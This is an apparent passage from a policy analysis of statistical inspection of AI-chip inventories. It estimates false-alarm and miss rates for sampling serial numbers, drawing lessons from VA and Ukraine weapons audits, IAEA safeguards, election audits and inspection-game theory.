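Most of the errors GAO traced arose because staff moved or disposed of equipment and nobody updated the inventory. In Washington, the list still included 550 old items that should have been removed, and these accounted for 9 of the 44 items the auditors could not find. In San Diego, the technicians had more accurate lists of their own, but the property office did not let them use the official system. The same could easily happen at an AI company, where the engineers' monitoring software may be correct while the list the legal department sends to the inspector is months old.

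The share of missing items that the VA later found or explained varied widely. A 2006 count at the headquarters found about 2,700 items missing, and by February 2007 research had reduced the number to 1,162, a drop of 57 percent. The 2007 count across the whole department initially found about 79,000 items missing. After several months of searching, 62,800 were still missing, so staff had found or accounted for only about 21 percent. At the sites that GAO tested, staff located one of 5,309 missing items in North Texas, 437 of 3,663 in Boston, and 281 of 1,595 at the headquarters. GAO did not verify the VA's figures.

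VA officials believed that many of the remaining items were old equipment that staff had thrown away. They may well have been right, but the hospitals had not always recorded disposals, so nobody could tell a scrapped computer from a stolen one. Staff in Indianapolis did produce a disposal form for a missing MRI scanner, but neither the property number nor the serial number on the form matched the scanner in the auditors' sample.

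VA policy allowed for some errors. A unit's next count was due in 12 months if its list was at least 95 percent accurate, and within 6 months if it was not. The shorter interval was a penalty for bad records, which the policy did not treat as evidence of theft.

### Serial numbers of weapons sent to Ukraine

The US also keeps inventories by serial number for some of the weapons it gives to other countries, including Javelin and Stinger missiles and night-vision devices. These weapons are expensive and attractive to thieves, so they resemble accelerators more than office computers do. But the ones in Ukraine are in a war, where armies fire them, lose them and move them without recording it.

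The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) reported in *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) that serial-number inventories were overdue in June 2023 for weapons worth $1.005 billion, or 59 percent of the total value. An inventory is overdue if nobody has checked the weapon within 90 days of its entry in the database, or within a year of the last check, so this figure doesn't measure how many weapons were missing. DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that the overdue share had fallen from 60 to 12 percent of the weapons by May 2024, largely because Ukraine's armed forces had begun to send quarterly reports.

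Those reports revealed errors in both directions. The Ukrainian forces had recorded 421 weapons as lost, destroyed or fired, but later reported that they still had them. They also reported serial numbers that were not in the American database, including some on night-vision devices that the US had delivered. The Pentagon blacked out the totals in the public version, so readers cannot calculate an error rate or the share of missing weapons later found.

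Of the weapons still overdue in April 2024, 67 percent had arrived in 2022, and nobody had checked 91 percent of those since they arrived. More than half of the unchecked weapons were types that an army uses up, such as missiles. DoD OIG thought that Ukrainian soldiers had probably fired many of them before the forces began recording firings by serial number. This is plausible, but nobody can now confirm it for a particular missile. Similarly, if an operator scrapped an accelerator without recording it, nobody could later confirm what had happened to it.

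Late reports were another cause of error. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (2024) found that, where the date of the loss was known, final reports came an average of 301 days after the loss, about ten times the permitted period. If the invented data center took that long to delete each removed chip from its records, and removed 9 percent of its chips a year, the formula from the previous section would give an absence rate of 7.4 percent. War would not delay a data center's updates, but the data center may have little reason to make them quickly if nobody inspects it.

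None of this shows how much of the discrepancy was due to diversion. The evaluation of loss reports did not assess whether weapons had been diverted. It counted a weapon as lost if it was neither accounted for nor known to have been destroyed, which would include stolen weapons.

To correct the database fully, the Americans needed both a weapon's serial number from the field and a record of where it had come from and under which program. An inspector who finds an unlisted accelerator should likewise ask for its delivery record. The database also had no inventory data for 30 percent of the weapons that third countries had passed on to Ukraine, because the State Department could approve such transfers without telling the office that monitored the weapons. A chip registry would have the same gap if an accelerator changed owners and only the seller reported it.

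### Why accelerator records may be better or worse

The VA's rates are almost certainly too high for accelerators. The items in the 2007 audit had cost an average of about $2,700, and the VA's inventories included monitors, printers and laptops that employees took home. San Diego had left equipment worth less than $5,000 out of its regular counts. GAO concluded that "essentially no one was accountable" for the equipment at the four sites. An accelerator costs far more and stays in a locked building, where a small group of technicians looks after it. Unlike with an office monitor, the operator's software can read its serial number at any time. The VA figures are also nearly twenty years old.

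Annual equipment counts helped even at the VA. Indianapolis had done them for several years, and the auditors found no wrong serial numbers in its sample, which suggests a true error rate below 4 percent. But they could not find 6 percent of the items, so the equipment list was still inaccurate.

Some features of AI data centers raise the error rate. Technicians often replace failed modules and may forget to record a swap. A company that installs tens of thousands of chips in a few months may build its first inventory from shipping lists that nobody has yet checked against the racks. A mistake in one of those lists would put errors in the records of many chips.

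An inspecting body could measure the error rate in a trial round. If an inspector drew 300 chips and all matched their records, she could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the entries would fail a check for any reason. If some did not match, she would have to trace each mismatch to its cause before she could say how many were clerical errors.

### What automatic inventory software can correct

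Software can remove most typing errors by reading the serial numbers from the chips. NVIDIA offers a free service called Fleet Intelligence, in which a small program on each server reports on its GPUs to a database that NVIDIA runs, where the operator can see the whole fleet by location. Such a tool does not record the tray's number in place of the module's, and after a swap the new module appears as soon as the server is running again. An operator who compared the software's list with the declared inventory every day could correct most of the errors in the table before an inspector arrived.

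The software covers only running servers on which the operator has installed it. A failed module in a cage, a spare on a shelf and a chip on its way to the maker all disappear from the list, just as a diverted chip does. Locations are also less reliable than serial numbers. NVIDIA groups servers by the physical or cloud location under which the operator enrolled them, so a server that moves to another building could keep its old label until somebody changes it.

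For the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the service can also check that a GPU is genuine and that its firmware is unaltered. The chip signs a set of measurements with a certificate stored in its hardware, and NVIDIA compares them with the expected values, daily or on request. This doesn't work on Hopper GPUs such as the H100, so an inspector who relies on an H100's reported serial number is still trusting the operator's machine.

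A chipmaker's own database can help catch mistyped serial numbers. AMD lets customers scan a barcode or enter a serial number and receive a signed record of how it made the part, including the production lot, the wafer and the factory. If a registry checked every new entry against such a service, a mistyped number should produce either no record or the record of a different part. But AMD's records end with the finished silicon, so they don't show who bought the chip or where it is now.

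At the invented site, software could confirm nearly all of the running chips. It could not check the 148 that are away for repair, so somebody would still have to record by hand where each one went.

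## How many missing chips should trigger an alarm

The alarm threshold depends mainly on how many chips are absent for innocent reasons. If 1 percent of an honest site's chips are away or wrongly recorded, an inspector who wants to detect the diversion of 5 percent can draw 155 serial numbers and raise an alarm at the fifth discrepancy. An honest site would then set off an alarm about once in 50 visits, and a site that had also diverted 5 percent of its chips would escape detection about once in 23. A rule that only counts discrepancies cannot find a diversion much smaller than the honest absence rate. To find one, the inspector has to learn what happened to each absent chip and count only the unexplained absences.

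### Why one missing chip is too few

At the hypothetical data center, 59 draws have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 diverted chips. Suppose instead that no chips have been diverted, but 1 percent are absent for innocent reasons. The chance that all 59 sampled chips are present is 0.99^59, or about 55 percent, so inspectors have a 45 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing. If they visited 100 such sites and opened an inquiry at each one with a missing chip, they would open about 45 inquiries at sites where no chips had been diverted.

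A larger sample raises the false alarm rate. An inspector who wanted to catch the diversion of 1 percent of the chips would need to draw 299, and 95 percent of honest sites would then fail.

The 1 percent rate is rounded from the 1.05 percent estimated for repairs, moves and loans under fairly pessimistic assumptions. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, 59 draws would produce a false alarm in only 6 percent of visits. The one-chip rule could work for an operator with quick repairs and excellent records, but an inspecting body can't assume that every operator is this well run.

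Nuclear inspectors have used the same rule. In a statistics manual the IAEA (1982) wrote for its inspectors, they check a random sample of the items on a plant's list, such as containers of uranium powder. A single "defect", meaning an item whose contents differ grossly from the record, counts as detection, because this rule needs the fewest checks. The manual sets the test's false alarm probability at zero because an inspector cannot find a defect where there are none. This assumes that an honest inventory contains no defects, but an honest chip inventory contains some.

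The manual lists three possible responses to a single defect, all short of an accusation. Inspectors could check every item in the group and correct the records, give the plant time to improve its records before another inspection, or estimate how much the defect changes the plant's overall balance of nuclear material. The manual describes the last as the most likely.

Election auditors face a similar problem. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, describes audits in which officials pick precincts at random and compare the electronic totals with a hand count of the paper ballots. One bad precinct typically leads to a wider investigation, but honest counts also disagree. Recounts in New Hampshire typically differed from the machine count by 0.5 to 1.0 percent, and Aslam and colleagues note that manipulation of a similar size might pass as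 normal. An election auditor can allow for honest error by accepting a precinct whose two totals are close enough, but the right chip is either in its place or not, so a chip inspector has to apply the tolerance to the number of discrepancies in the sample.

### Setting the sample and the tolerance together

Let X be the number of discrepancies among n sampled chips, so that an alarm means X > c. If each chip is absent with probability q, independently of the others, the probability of exactly i discrepancies is C(n, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i). Adding these up from i = 0 to c gives the chance that an honest site passes, so

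false alarm probability = 1 − Σ C(n, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i)

With n = 155 and q = 0.01, an honest site has no discrepancies 21 percent of the time, one 33 percent, two 26 percent, three 13 percent and four 5 percent. These add up to 98 percent, so with c = 4, where five or more discrepancies trigger the alarm, the false alarm probability is 2 percent.

At a site where the operator has diverted a share d of the chips, some of the remaining chips are also absent for innocent reasons. The total share that the inspector can't find is

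p = d + (1 − d) × q

and the site escapes if the sample contains c discrepancies or fewer:

miss probability = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

If d is 5 percent and q is 1 percent, p is 5.95 percent. The inspector would find 9.2 discrepancies on average in 155 draws, and the chance of finding four or fewer is 4.3 percent.

To choose n and c, an inspecting body can start with c = 0, find the smallest sample that keeps the miss probability at or below 5 percent, and calculate the resulting false alarm probability. That sample is 49 chips, and the false alarm probability is 39 percent. With c = 1, the sample grows to 78 chips and the false alarm probability falls to 18 percent. With c = 2, the figures are 104 chips and 9 percent, and with c = 3, they are 128 chips and 4 percent. Each extra discrepancy the inspector tolerates requires about 25 more draws and roughly halves the false alarm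 probability.

| Honest absence rate | Share diverted | Draws (n) | Tolerance (c) | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 59 | 0 | 45% | 3% |
| 1% | 5% | 59 | 1 | 12% | 13% |
| 1% | 5% | 59 | 2 | 2% | 31% |
| 1% | 5% | 155 | 3 | 7% | 2% |
| 1% | 5% | 155 | 4 | 2% | 4% |
| 1% | 5% | 155 | 5 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 155 | 4 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 2% | 5% | 155 | 4 | 20% | 2% |
| 2% | 5% | 220 | 8 | 3% | 3% |
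| 1% | 1% | 155 | 4 | 2% | 80% |
| 1% | 1% | 1,600 | 22 | 6% | 4% |

For a fixed sample, raising the tolerance always reduces false alarms but increases misses. Only a larger sample reduces both. If examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day, as Baker assumed, going from 59 to 155 draws raises the capacity lost per visit from 0.08 to 0.21 percent of the site's yearly total. That seems a modest loss for cutting false alarms from 45 to 2 percent.

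The table also shows that the results depend heavily on the estimate of q. A check designed for a rate of 1 percent gives a false alarm on one visit in five if the true rate is 2 percent. If the true rate is lower than expected, the check misses more diversions, because honest absences use up less of the allowance and the diverter can use the rest. The inspecting body should therefore calculate false alarms with the highest plausible rate and misses with the lowest. If it knows only that q lies between 0.5 and 2 percent, it can draw 300 chips, nearly twice as many as it would need if it knew q, and set c = 10. False alarms then stay at or below 4 percent and misses at or below 6 percent across the range.

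### Small sites

The binomial formula lets the number of absent chips vary from day to day. If an inspector instead knows, or wants to assume, that exactly A of the N declared chips are absent on the day of the visit, she needs the hypergeometric formula, which extends the exact calculation for the one-chip rule to any number of discrepancies:

probability of i discrepancies = C(A, i) × C(N − A, n − i) / C(N, n)

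Both error probabilities follow from adding up these terms as before. The results are close to those of the binomial formula at a site with 20,000 chips, but they differ at a site with 400 chips, of which four are innocently absent. A sample of 155 from the smaller site can't contain more than four absent chips, so a false alarm is impossible with c = 4, although the binomial formula gives a probability of 2 percent. If the operator has also diverted 20 chips, 24 are absent, and the miss probability is 1.6 percent instead of the 4.3 percent given by the binomial formula.

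The hypergeometric formula gives the false alarm rate for a day on which exactly four chips are absent from an honest site. But a site that averages four absences will have six or seven on some days, and the inspecting body sets its tolerance before it knows how many chips will be absent. The binomial formula is therefore the safer choice for calculating false alarms. The hypergeometric formula fits better for calculating misses, because the inspecting body chooses the number of diverted chips it wants to catch. This formula also allows a smaller sample at a small site.

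### What a tolerance gives away when a diverter spreads the loss

Under the one-chip rule, a diverter gains little by spreading his thefts across several groups of chips, but a tolerance removes this protection. The IAEA manual gives the example of a fuel plant whose uranium is in seven groups of items. The inspector samples enough items in each group to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kilograms from that group alone. A diverter who takes less from each group faces a smaller risk in each, but his chances of escaping detection in the separate groups multiply to about the same overall chance. In three examples of how he might divide the 1,500 kilograms, the result was between 4.3 and 4.9 percent.

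The same holds for chips if they are never missing for innocent reasons. If a diverter takes 1,000 chips from one site of 20,000, drawing 59 chips there gives a 5 percent chance of missing all 1,000. If he takes 200 from each of five such sites, drawing 59 chips at each site gives the same chance of missing all 1,000.

With a tolerance, a diverter can lower his chance of being caught by spreading the theft across sites. Suppose the honest absence rate is 1 percent and inspectors use n = 155 and c = 4 at every site. A diverter who takes 1,000 chips from one site escapes detection 4 percent of the time. If he takes 200 from each of five sites, each site passes 80 percent of the time, and all five pass 33 percent of the time. An operator with several sites therefore needs a limit on its total number of discrepancies as well as a limit for each site.

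### Why counting fails for small diversions

The sample has to be much larger when the diverted share is as small as the honest absence rate. If 1 percent of chips at the invented site are innocently absent, the inspector needs about 1,600 draws to detect the diversion of another 1 percent, compared with 299 if every absence were suspicious. Detecting the loss of 20 chips, or 0.1 percent, with both error rates at 5 percent would take about 115,000 draws, but the site has only 20,000 chips. Even checking every chip wouldn't help. An honest site would have 200 absences on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so 220 absences would not be very surprising.

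Baker's estimate for a worldwide regime has the same problem on a larger scale. He assumed that a serious violation would involve 10,000 to 100,000 chips in a world with 2.5 billion suitable chips, a number he chose to be far above current production. For a 90 percent chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 chips a year to catch a violation of 100,000 chips, and about 580,000 a year to catch one of 10,000.

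The calculation works because a sample that contains a few diverted chips on average is very likely to contain at least one. Under what Aslam and colleagues call the Rule of Three, a sample expected to contain three bad items includes at least one 95 percent of the time. For 90 percent, an expected number of 2.3 is enough. If 10,000 of 2.5 billion chips are diverted, a sample of 580,000 contains 2.3 of them on average.

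If 1 percent of chips were absent for innocent reasons, the same sample would also contain about 5,800 of them, with a standard deviation of 76. The diverted chips would raise that number to 5,802, and no choice of c could separate the two cases. At the lowest absence rate estimated earlier, 0.03 percent for the Delta supercomputer, the inspectors would still find 174 innocent absences, with a standard deviation of 13. To detect the diversion by counting alone, with 5 percent false alarms and a 90 percent chance of detection, they would need about 160 million draws at that rate. At an absence rate of 1 percent, they would need over five billion, twice the number of chips in the world.

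More draws would not solve the problem, because the inspecting body doesn't know the honest absence rate, q, exactly. The diversion adds 0.0004 percentage points to the absence rate, and nobody will ever know q that precisely. The IAEA manual describes the same limit for measurements of nuclear material. Random errors average out as inspectors measure more items, but a systematic error, such as a badly calibrated scale, does not. In one of the manual's examples, inspectors try to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium from a fuel plant where the systematic errors have a standard deviation of about 5 kilograms. With a false alarm probability of 5 percent, they would miss the loss about half the time, however many samples they took.

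Baker's figure assumes that the diverted chips come from many sites, with few taken from each. If all 10,000 came from one site with 20,000 chips, 59 draws there would yield about 30 discrepancies. Counting discrepancies fails only if the diverter keeps the share of chips taken from each site below the honest absence rate.

### Counting only what stays unexplained

An innocent absence usually has an explanation that the inspector can check. If she follows up each discrepancy and applies the tolerance only to those that stay unresolved, the relevant rate falls from q to

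u = q × (1 − s)

where s is the share of innocent absences that the follow-up resolves.

Suppose that q is 1 percent and the operator can explain 95 percent of its innocent absences, so u is 0.05 percent. With 59 draws and c = 0, an honest site would have a 3 percent chance of a false alarm. A site that had diverted 5 percent of its chips, and could not explain any of the diverted ones, would escape detection 5 percent of the time. An inspector counting raw discrepancies needed at least 128 draws to do about as well. For a diversion of 1 percent, 450 draws with c = 1 give a 2 percent chance of a false alarm and a 5 percent chance of a miss, whereas an inspector counting raw discrepancies needed 1,600 draws.

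Follow-up takes little work in a single visit, since 59 draws at an honest site produce an average of 0.6 discrepancies. It is less clear that an operator could explain 95 percent of them. At the headquarters of the Department of Veterans Affairs, research explained 57 percent of the items missing from the 2006 count. If an AI company did no better, u would be 0.43 percent, and the one-chip rule would give a false alarm in 22 percent of visits. The inspecting body would still need a tolerance above zero.

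The benefit also depends on how hard it is for the operator to give a false explanation for a diverted chip, which the section on how diversion can pass as ordinary absence covers. If the operator had convincing papers for half of the chips it diverted, the chance that 59 draws would miss a diversion of 5 percent of the chips would rise from 5 to 22 percent.

At the scale of Baker's estimate, even a very good follow-up leaves more innocent absences than diverted chips. To use the one-chip rule on 580,000 draws with a 5 percent false alarm probability, inspectors would have to explain all but one in about 110,000 innocent absences, which is unrealistic. But they could investigate unexplained absences individually instead of seeking a yes-or-no answer for the whole world. If they could explain 99.9 percent of innocent absences, about six would remain unexplained, along with the two or so diverted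 chips. Eight cases are few enough to investigate this way, and a quarter or more would be real diversions. If they could explain only 99 percent, about 60 cases would remain, 58 of them innocent.

The raw count is still useful for judging the quality of the inventory. If an inspector finds 12 discrepancies in 155 draws and the operator explains all of them, she has no reason to suspect diversion, but the inventory is bad enough to make the next check less reliable. The inspecting body can require the operator to correct its records and accept an earlier visit when raw discrepancies exceed one limit, and open an inquiry into diversion when unresolved discrepancies exceed a second, much lower limit. The 95 percent accuracy rule at the Department of Veterans Affairs worked like the first limit. Both limits use the same formulas, with q for the raw count and u for the unresolved one.

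### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

The formulas don't determine whether 2 percent false alarms and 4 percent misses is a good balance. That depends on how much harm each error does and how likely diversion is.

A false alarm takes up the operator's computing time and the inspecting body's staff time, and it damages the operator's reputation. On Baker's assumption, an inquiry that examined another 1,000 chips at the invented site would use 100,000 chip-days, or 1.4 percent of the site's yearly capacity. Frequent false alarms can also weaken the inspection regime, because inspectors who expect most alarms to be false may stop following them up.

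Caution about accusing a state can also make inspectors slow to act. The IAEA has long had the right to carry out special inspections when its other information is not enough to verify compliance. But Baker reports that the agency rarely does so, and that experts consider these inspections appropriate only when there is already credible evidence of a violation.

A missed diversion lets the diverter keep the chips and learn that the check can fail. It may also discredit the regime if it is discovered later. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while under inspection, and according to Baker, its program led governments to greatly strengthen the inspection system.

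The likelihood of diversion depends heavily on the setting. Baker found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared site under comprehensive safeguards, though Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. The known secret programs relied on undeclared sites. This suggests that cheating at inspected sites is rare, perhaps because of the inspections. For accelerators under export controls, the alleged scheme with replica servers suggests that diversion is more likely, at least for some resellers.

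With α for the false alarm probability and β for the miss probability, the usual symbols, the expected cost of errors per visit is

(1 − h) × α × F + h × β × L

where h is the chance that the site has diverted the stated number of chips, F is the cost of a false alarm and L is the cost of a miss. Suppose that h is 1 percent and n is 155. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the cheapest tolerance is c = 5. If it costs 100 times as much, the cheapest is c = 4, and if it costs 500 times as much, c = 3. The tolerance changes little even though the cost ratio changes by a factor of 25, so rough estimates of the costs are good enough.

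If one site in 100 has diverted 5 percent of its chips, about a third of alarms come from those sites when inspectors check 155 chips and allow up to four to be missing (n = 155, c = 4). When inspectors check 59 chips and raise an alarm if even one is missing, the share is 2 percent, so about 49 of every 50 inquiries would find no diversion.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of discrepancies. Four discrepancies in 155 draws are about half as likely at a site that has lost 5 percent of its chips as at an honest one, but five are 3.4 times as likely and six are 21 times as likely. The inspector should therefore report the count as well as the alarm.

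The terms "type I error" and "type II error" can be confusing because their meanings depend on the starting hypothesis. Nuclear safeguards start from the hypothesis that the operator is honest, so a type I error is a false alarm. Aslam and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the reported election result is wrong, which puts the burden of proof on the electronic count and makes a type I error a miss. An inspecting body that wanted operators to prove their chips were present could likewise start from the hypothesis that chips are missing. It would then set the miss probability first and accept whatever false alarm rate resulted.

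### The custom of two or three standard deviations

Nuclear safeguards conventionally raise an alarm when a plant's material balance exceeds a threshold set between two and three standard deviations of the measurement error. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, define the material balance as the starting inventory plus what came in, minus what went out and the final inventory. At an honest plant the true balance is zero, but measurement errors make the calculated one differ from it. Burr and colleagues explain that false alarms are rare at this threshold because the sum of many measurement errors roughly follows a bell curve. The false alarm probability is then 2.3 percent at two standard deviations and 0.13 percent at three.

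Applied to chips, the custom gives an alarm when the number of discrepancies exceeds

n × q + k × √(n × q × (1 − q))

With n = 155 and q = 1 percent, the average is 1.55 and the standard deviation is 1.24. Two standard deviations above the average is 4.03, which gives c = 4, and three standard deviations above is 5.3, which gives c = 5. The exact false alarm probabilities are 2.0 percent for c = 4 and 0.5 percent for c = 5. At three standard deviations, the bell curve understates the false alarm probability almost fourfold, because counts of rare events have a longer upper tail. The shortcut is good enough for a first guess, but the final threshold should come from the binomial formula.

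A more serious weakness is that the nuclear convention controls only false alarms. With 59 draws, a threshold of two standard deviations gives c = 2 and also a false alarm probability of about 2 percent, but the check then misses a 5 percent diversion 31 percent of the time. An inspecting body that adopted the convention would also need to set a minimum sample size to control its miss probability.

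### When the other side can respond

The chance of diversion depends partly on the tolerance, because an operator who knows the rules can respond to them. The cost calculation leaves this out and treats that chance as fixed. Inspection games, a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control studies in the 1960s, model this response. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the ideal result as an inspection scheme that induces legal behavior. In these models, detection matters mainly because it deters cheating.

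*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives a simple example, ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger who doesn't buy a ticket saves the fare but risks a fine. If inspectors check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, dodging the fare costs as much on average as paying it, so a higher fine allows fewer checks. Some violations are innocent here too, because passengers leave their monthly tickets at home, but Avenhaus reports that including them does not change the results significantly.

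Avenhaus then adds false alarms to a model of an arms control treaty. An honest state loses nothing if there is no alarm, and suffers some disruption D if there is a false one. A state that cheats pays a penalty P if the inspectors detect it and makes a gain G if they don't. Honesty pays better than cheating when

P × (1 − β) − G × β > D × α

The left side is the loss a cheating state can expect, and the right side is the loss an honest state can expect from false alarms. Frequent false alarms therefore weaken the incentive to be honest, because honesty gives a state less protection against losses.

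In the first version of the game, the false alarm probability is fixed and the inspector decides only whether to inspect. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, the state cheats with some probability, even when inspections are good enough to make cheating unprofitable. If the state were certain to be honest, inspections would produce only false alarms, and the inspector would do better not to inspect. But if the inspector never inspected, the state would do better to cheat.

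Avenhaus avoids this by changing the rules. The inspector always inspects, chooses the false alarm probability α, and announces it in a way that the state believes. This is called inspector leadership. Raising α makes the test stricter and lowers β, so at some value, α₀, cheating and honesty are equally attractive to the state. The state cheats if α is below α₀, while a higher α keeps it honest but causes needless false alarms. The inspector's best choice is therefore α₀, where the state behaves legally in equilibrium. In this model the right false alarm probability is the lowest one that deters cheating, and there is no special reason to use a convention such as two standard deviations.

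In a chip inspection, choosing α means choosing c. Take the invented site with n = 155, q = 1 percent and a possible diversion of 1,000 chips. Suppose the operator loses 1 unit from a false alarm, values the diverted chips at 100 units, and faces a penalty of 10 units. With c = 4 the operator expects to lose 5.2 units by cheating, so it stays honest. With c = 5 it expects to gain 0.5 units, so it cheats. The inspecting body should therefore announce c = 4. A heavier penalty would allow a higher threshold. If the penalty were 50 units, the inspecting body could announce c = 7, and the false alarm probability would fall from 2 percent to 0.02 percent.

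These results rest on two assumptions that may not hold for chips. One is that an alarm at a cheating site leads to the penalty. In a spot check, an alarm only opens an inquiry, and the operator may explain away the missing chips. If inquiries proved diversion only half the time, a penalty of 10 units would not deter the operator at any tolerance, because even if every check raised the alarm, the operator would be penalized only half the time. The penalty would have to exceed the 100 units that the chips are worth.

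The other assumption is that the state has only one way to cheat, with a fixed gain. In practice, an operator can choose how many chips to divert. At c = 4, diverting 200 chips instead of 1,000 reduces the gain to 20 units but raises the chance of escaping detection from 4 percent to 80 percent. The penalty has to be above 81 units to deter the smaller diversion, compared with about 5 for the larger one. A tolerance that deters a diversion of 1,000 chips may therefore encourage several smaller ones, unless the inspecting body also follows up single discrepancies.

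P, G and D are also hard to quantify. The value of diverted chips can be estimated from prices, but the penalty depends on politics as much as law, particularly when the operator is a state. Avenhaus calls his treaty model conceptual, meaning that it helps people understand the problem, whereas the ticket model can be used to decide how often to check.

Officials have objected to such models because the models assume that a state might break an agreement it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that honest behavior is the state's best choice without working out what it would gain by cheating. The same applies to an honest chip operator. Calculating what the operator could gain from diverting chips does not accuse it of anything, and an inspecting body needs that calculation to justify saying that its tolerance is strict enough.

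## What changes when absences cluster and checks are repeated

The 155-chip plan, which raises an alarm at the fifth discrepancy, gives a false alarm on 2 percent of visits if every honest site has 1 percent of its chips absent. If honest sites average 1 percent but differ widely, the rate is about 8 percent. Across hundreds of sites, most alarms will then be false unless cheating is common. However, an inspector who repeats checks can add up the evidence across chips and visits, which can reveal small diversions that any single visit would probably miss.

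### Trays, racks and defective batches

Suppose that 200 of the 20,000 chips at the invented site are away on the day of the visit, either as 200 single modules or as 25 complete trays of eight. If the inspector draws serial numbers at random from the whole list, the false alarm probability is 2 percent in both cases. Each draw has a 1 percent chance of landing on an absent chip, and the hypergeometric formula depends on how many chips are absent, not on how they are grouped.

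Clustering makes the total number of absent chips vary more. If chips leave one at a time, a site that averages 200 absences has a standard deviation of about 14 chips. If they leave in trays of eight, the average is 25 trays with a standard deviation of 5 trays, or 40 chips. If they leave in racks of 32, the standard deviation is 80 chips. This added variation raises the false alarm probability only a little, to about 2.4 percent for trays and 3.5 percent for racks.

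A defective batch raises the false alarm probability more. If the maker recalls 400 chips while the usual 200 are away, 3 percent of the inventory is absent, and the false alarm probability is 50 percent until the chips return. Other customers have probably received chips from the same batch, so checks at several honest sites may raise false alarms in the same month.

### When honest sites differ

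Differences between operators last longer than a recall. One operator has a quick repair contract and corrects its list every day, while another waits three months for repairs. Suppose the honest absence rate across sites follows a beta distribution, a common choice for a proportion that varies, with a mean and standard deviation of 1 percent each. Many sites then have rates near zero, and about one in seven has a rate above 2 percent.

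The number of discrepancies in 155 draws now varies with both chance and the quality of the site. The probability of five or more discrepancies at an honest site rises from 2.0 to 8.3 percent. About three quarters of these false alarms come from the one-seventh of sites with a rate above 2 percent. The probability of missing a diversion of 1,000 chips also rises, from 4 to about 6 percent.

Raising the tolerance to seven for everyone would bring false alarms back to 2 percent, but at a site with average records the check would then miss the diversion of 1,000 chips 29 percent of the time. Setting a separate baseline for each operator works better. The baseline is the absence rate an inspector should expect from that operator when no chips have been diverted.

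| Operator's baseline | Draws | Tolerance | False alarms | Misses (5% diverted) | False alarms under the 155-chip plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90 | 1 | 1% | 5% | almost none |
| 1% | 155 | 4 | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 2% | 220 | 8 | 3% | 3% | 20% |

The operator with poor records gets a higher tolerance, but its inspection also takes longer and puts more servers out of service, so it has a reason to improve its records. The larger sample makes up for the higher tolerance only when the diversion is large. A diverter who takes 1 percent of the chips is still less likely to be caught at the site with the 2 percent baseline.

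### Where a baseline comes from

A few visits do not give a reliable baseline discrepancy rate. If an inspector makes four visits to one operator, draws 155 chips each time and finds a total of six discrepancies, the estimated rate is just under 1 percent. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 2.1 percent, so the 155-chip plan could have a false alarm probability from almost zero to more than 20 percent.

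Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. The IAEA sets some of its alarm limits from the measurement errors seen in earlier inspections, and it has to separate variation within inspections from variation between them. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) simulates how much past data the IAEA needs for this. Two earlier inspections with two measured items each left the limits too uncertain. Three or five inspections with ten items each, which Burr and colleagues consider feasible, gave much better results. The typical error in the calculated sample size was about 13 items with the smallest data set and about 6 with the largest (five inspections of 100 items each).

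For chips, an inspecting body can combine a site's own record with the average for all sites. Under the beta distribution above, the best estimate after x discrepancies in n draws is

baseline = (0.98 + x) / (98 + n)

The average for all sites therefore carries the same weight as 98 draws. A new site starts with a baseline of 1 percent. After 620 draws, the baseline falls to 0.14 percent if there were no discrepancies and rises to 2.2 percent if there were 15. Only discrepancies with a proven innocent cause should count in x, since diverted chips would otherwise raise the operator's allowance.

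Each chip generation also needs its own average, since failure rates and defects differ between models. Pooling ten sites with the same model gives 6,200 draws in a year of quarterly visits. With 60 discrepancies, the 95 percent interval narrows to between about 0.7 and 1.3 percent. The interval applies to the group's average, though, and one site may still be much worse than the others. There are no public data on how much the absence rate varies between accelerator sites, so the 1 percent standard deviation is only an illustration.

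### Checking whole trays

An inspector who has opened a server can read all eight serial numbers almost as easily as one. But if chips go missing only in whole trays, reading all 160 chips in 20 servers gives only as much information as 20 separate draws. One absent tray produces eight discrepancies, which exceeds the tolerance of four and raises an alarm. At an honest site with 1 percent of its trays away, a sample of 20 trays includes at least one absent tray 18 percent of the time. If the operator has also diverted 125 of the site's 2,500 trays, the sample includes no absent tray 29 percent of the time. False alarms and missed diversions are therefore both far more common than with 155 randomly chosen chips.

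Inspectors can correct this by drawing 155 trays, counting the absent ones and applying the tolerance of four to that count. The two error probabilities then return to about 2 and 4 percent. This takes little more of the site out of service than drawing 155 random chips, which already sit in about 150 different servers.

The inspector can separately count single missing modules on the trays that are present. She checks about 1,240 chips, and at an honest site that loses 1 percent of its modules one at a time, around 12 of these would be missing. With a tolerance of 20, the false alarm probability is about 2 percent. If the operator has also removed 200 modules one by one, this count detects the removal about 80 percent of the time, compared with only 20 percent for 155 single draws. A diverter who knew this would take whole trays, so the inspector still needs to count absent trays.

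### How many alarms are real

A regime that visits each of 500 sites four times a year makes 2,000 visits. If all the sites are honest and each visit has a 2 percent false alarm probability, the regime produces about 40 false alarms a year. If the sites differ as in the beta example and inspectors use the same plan everywhere, it produces about 166.

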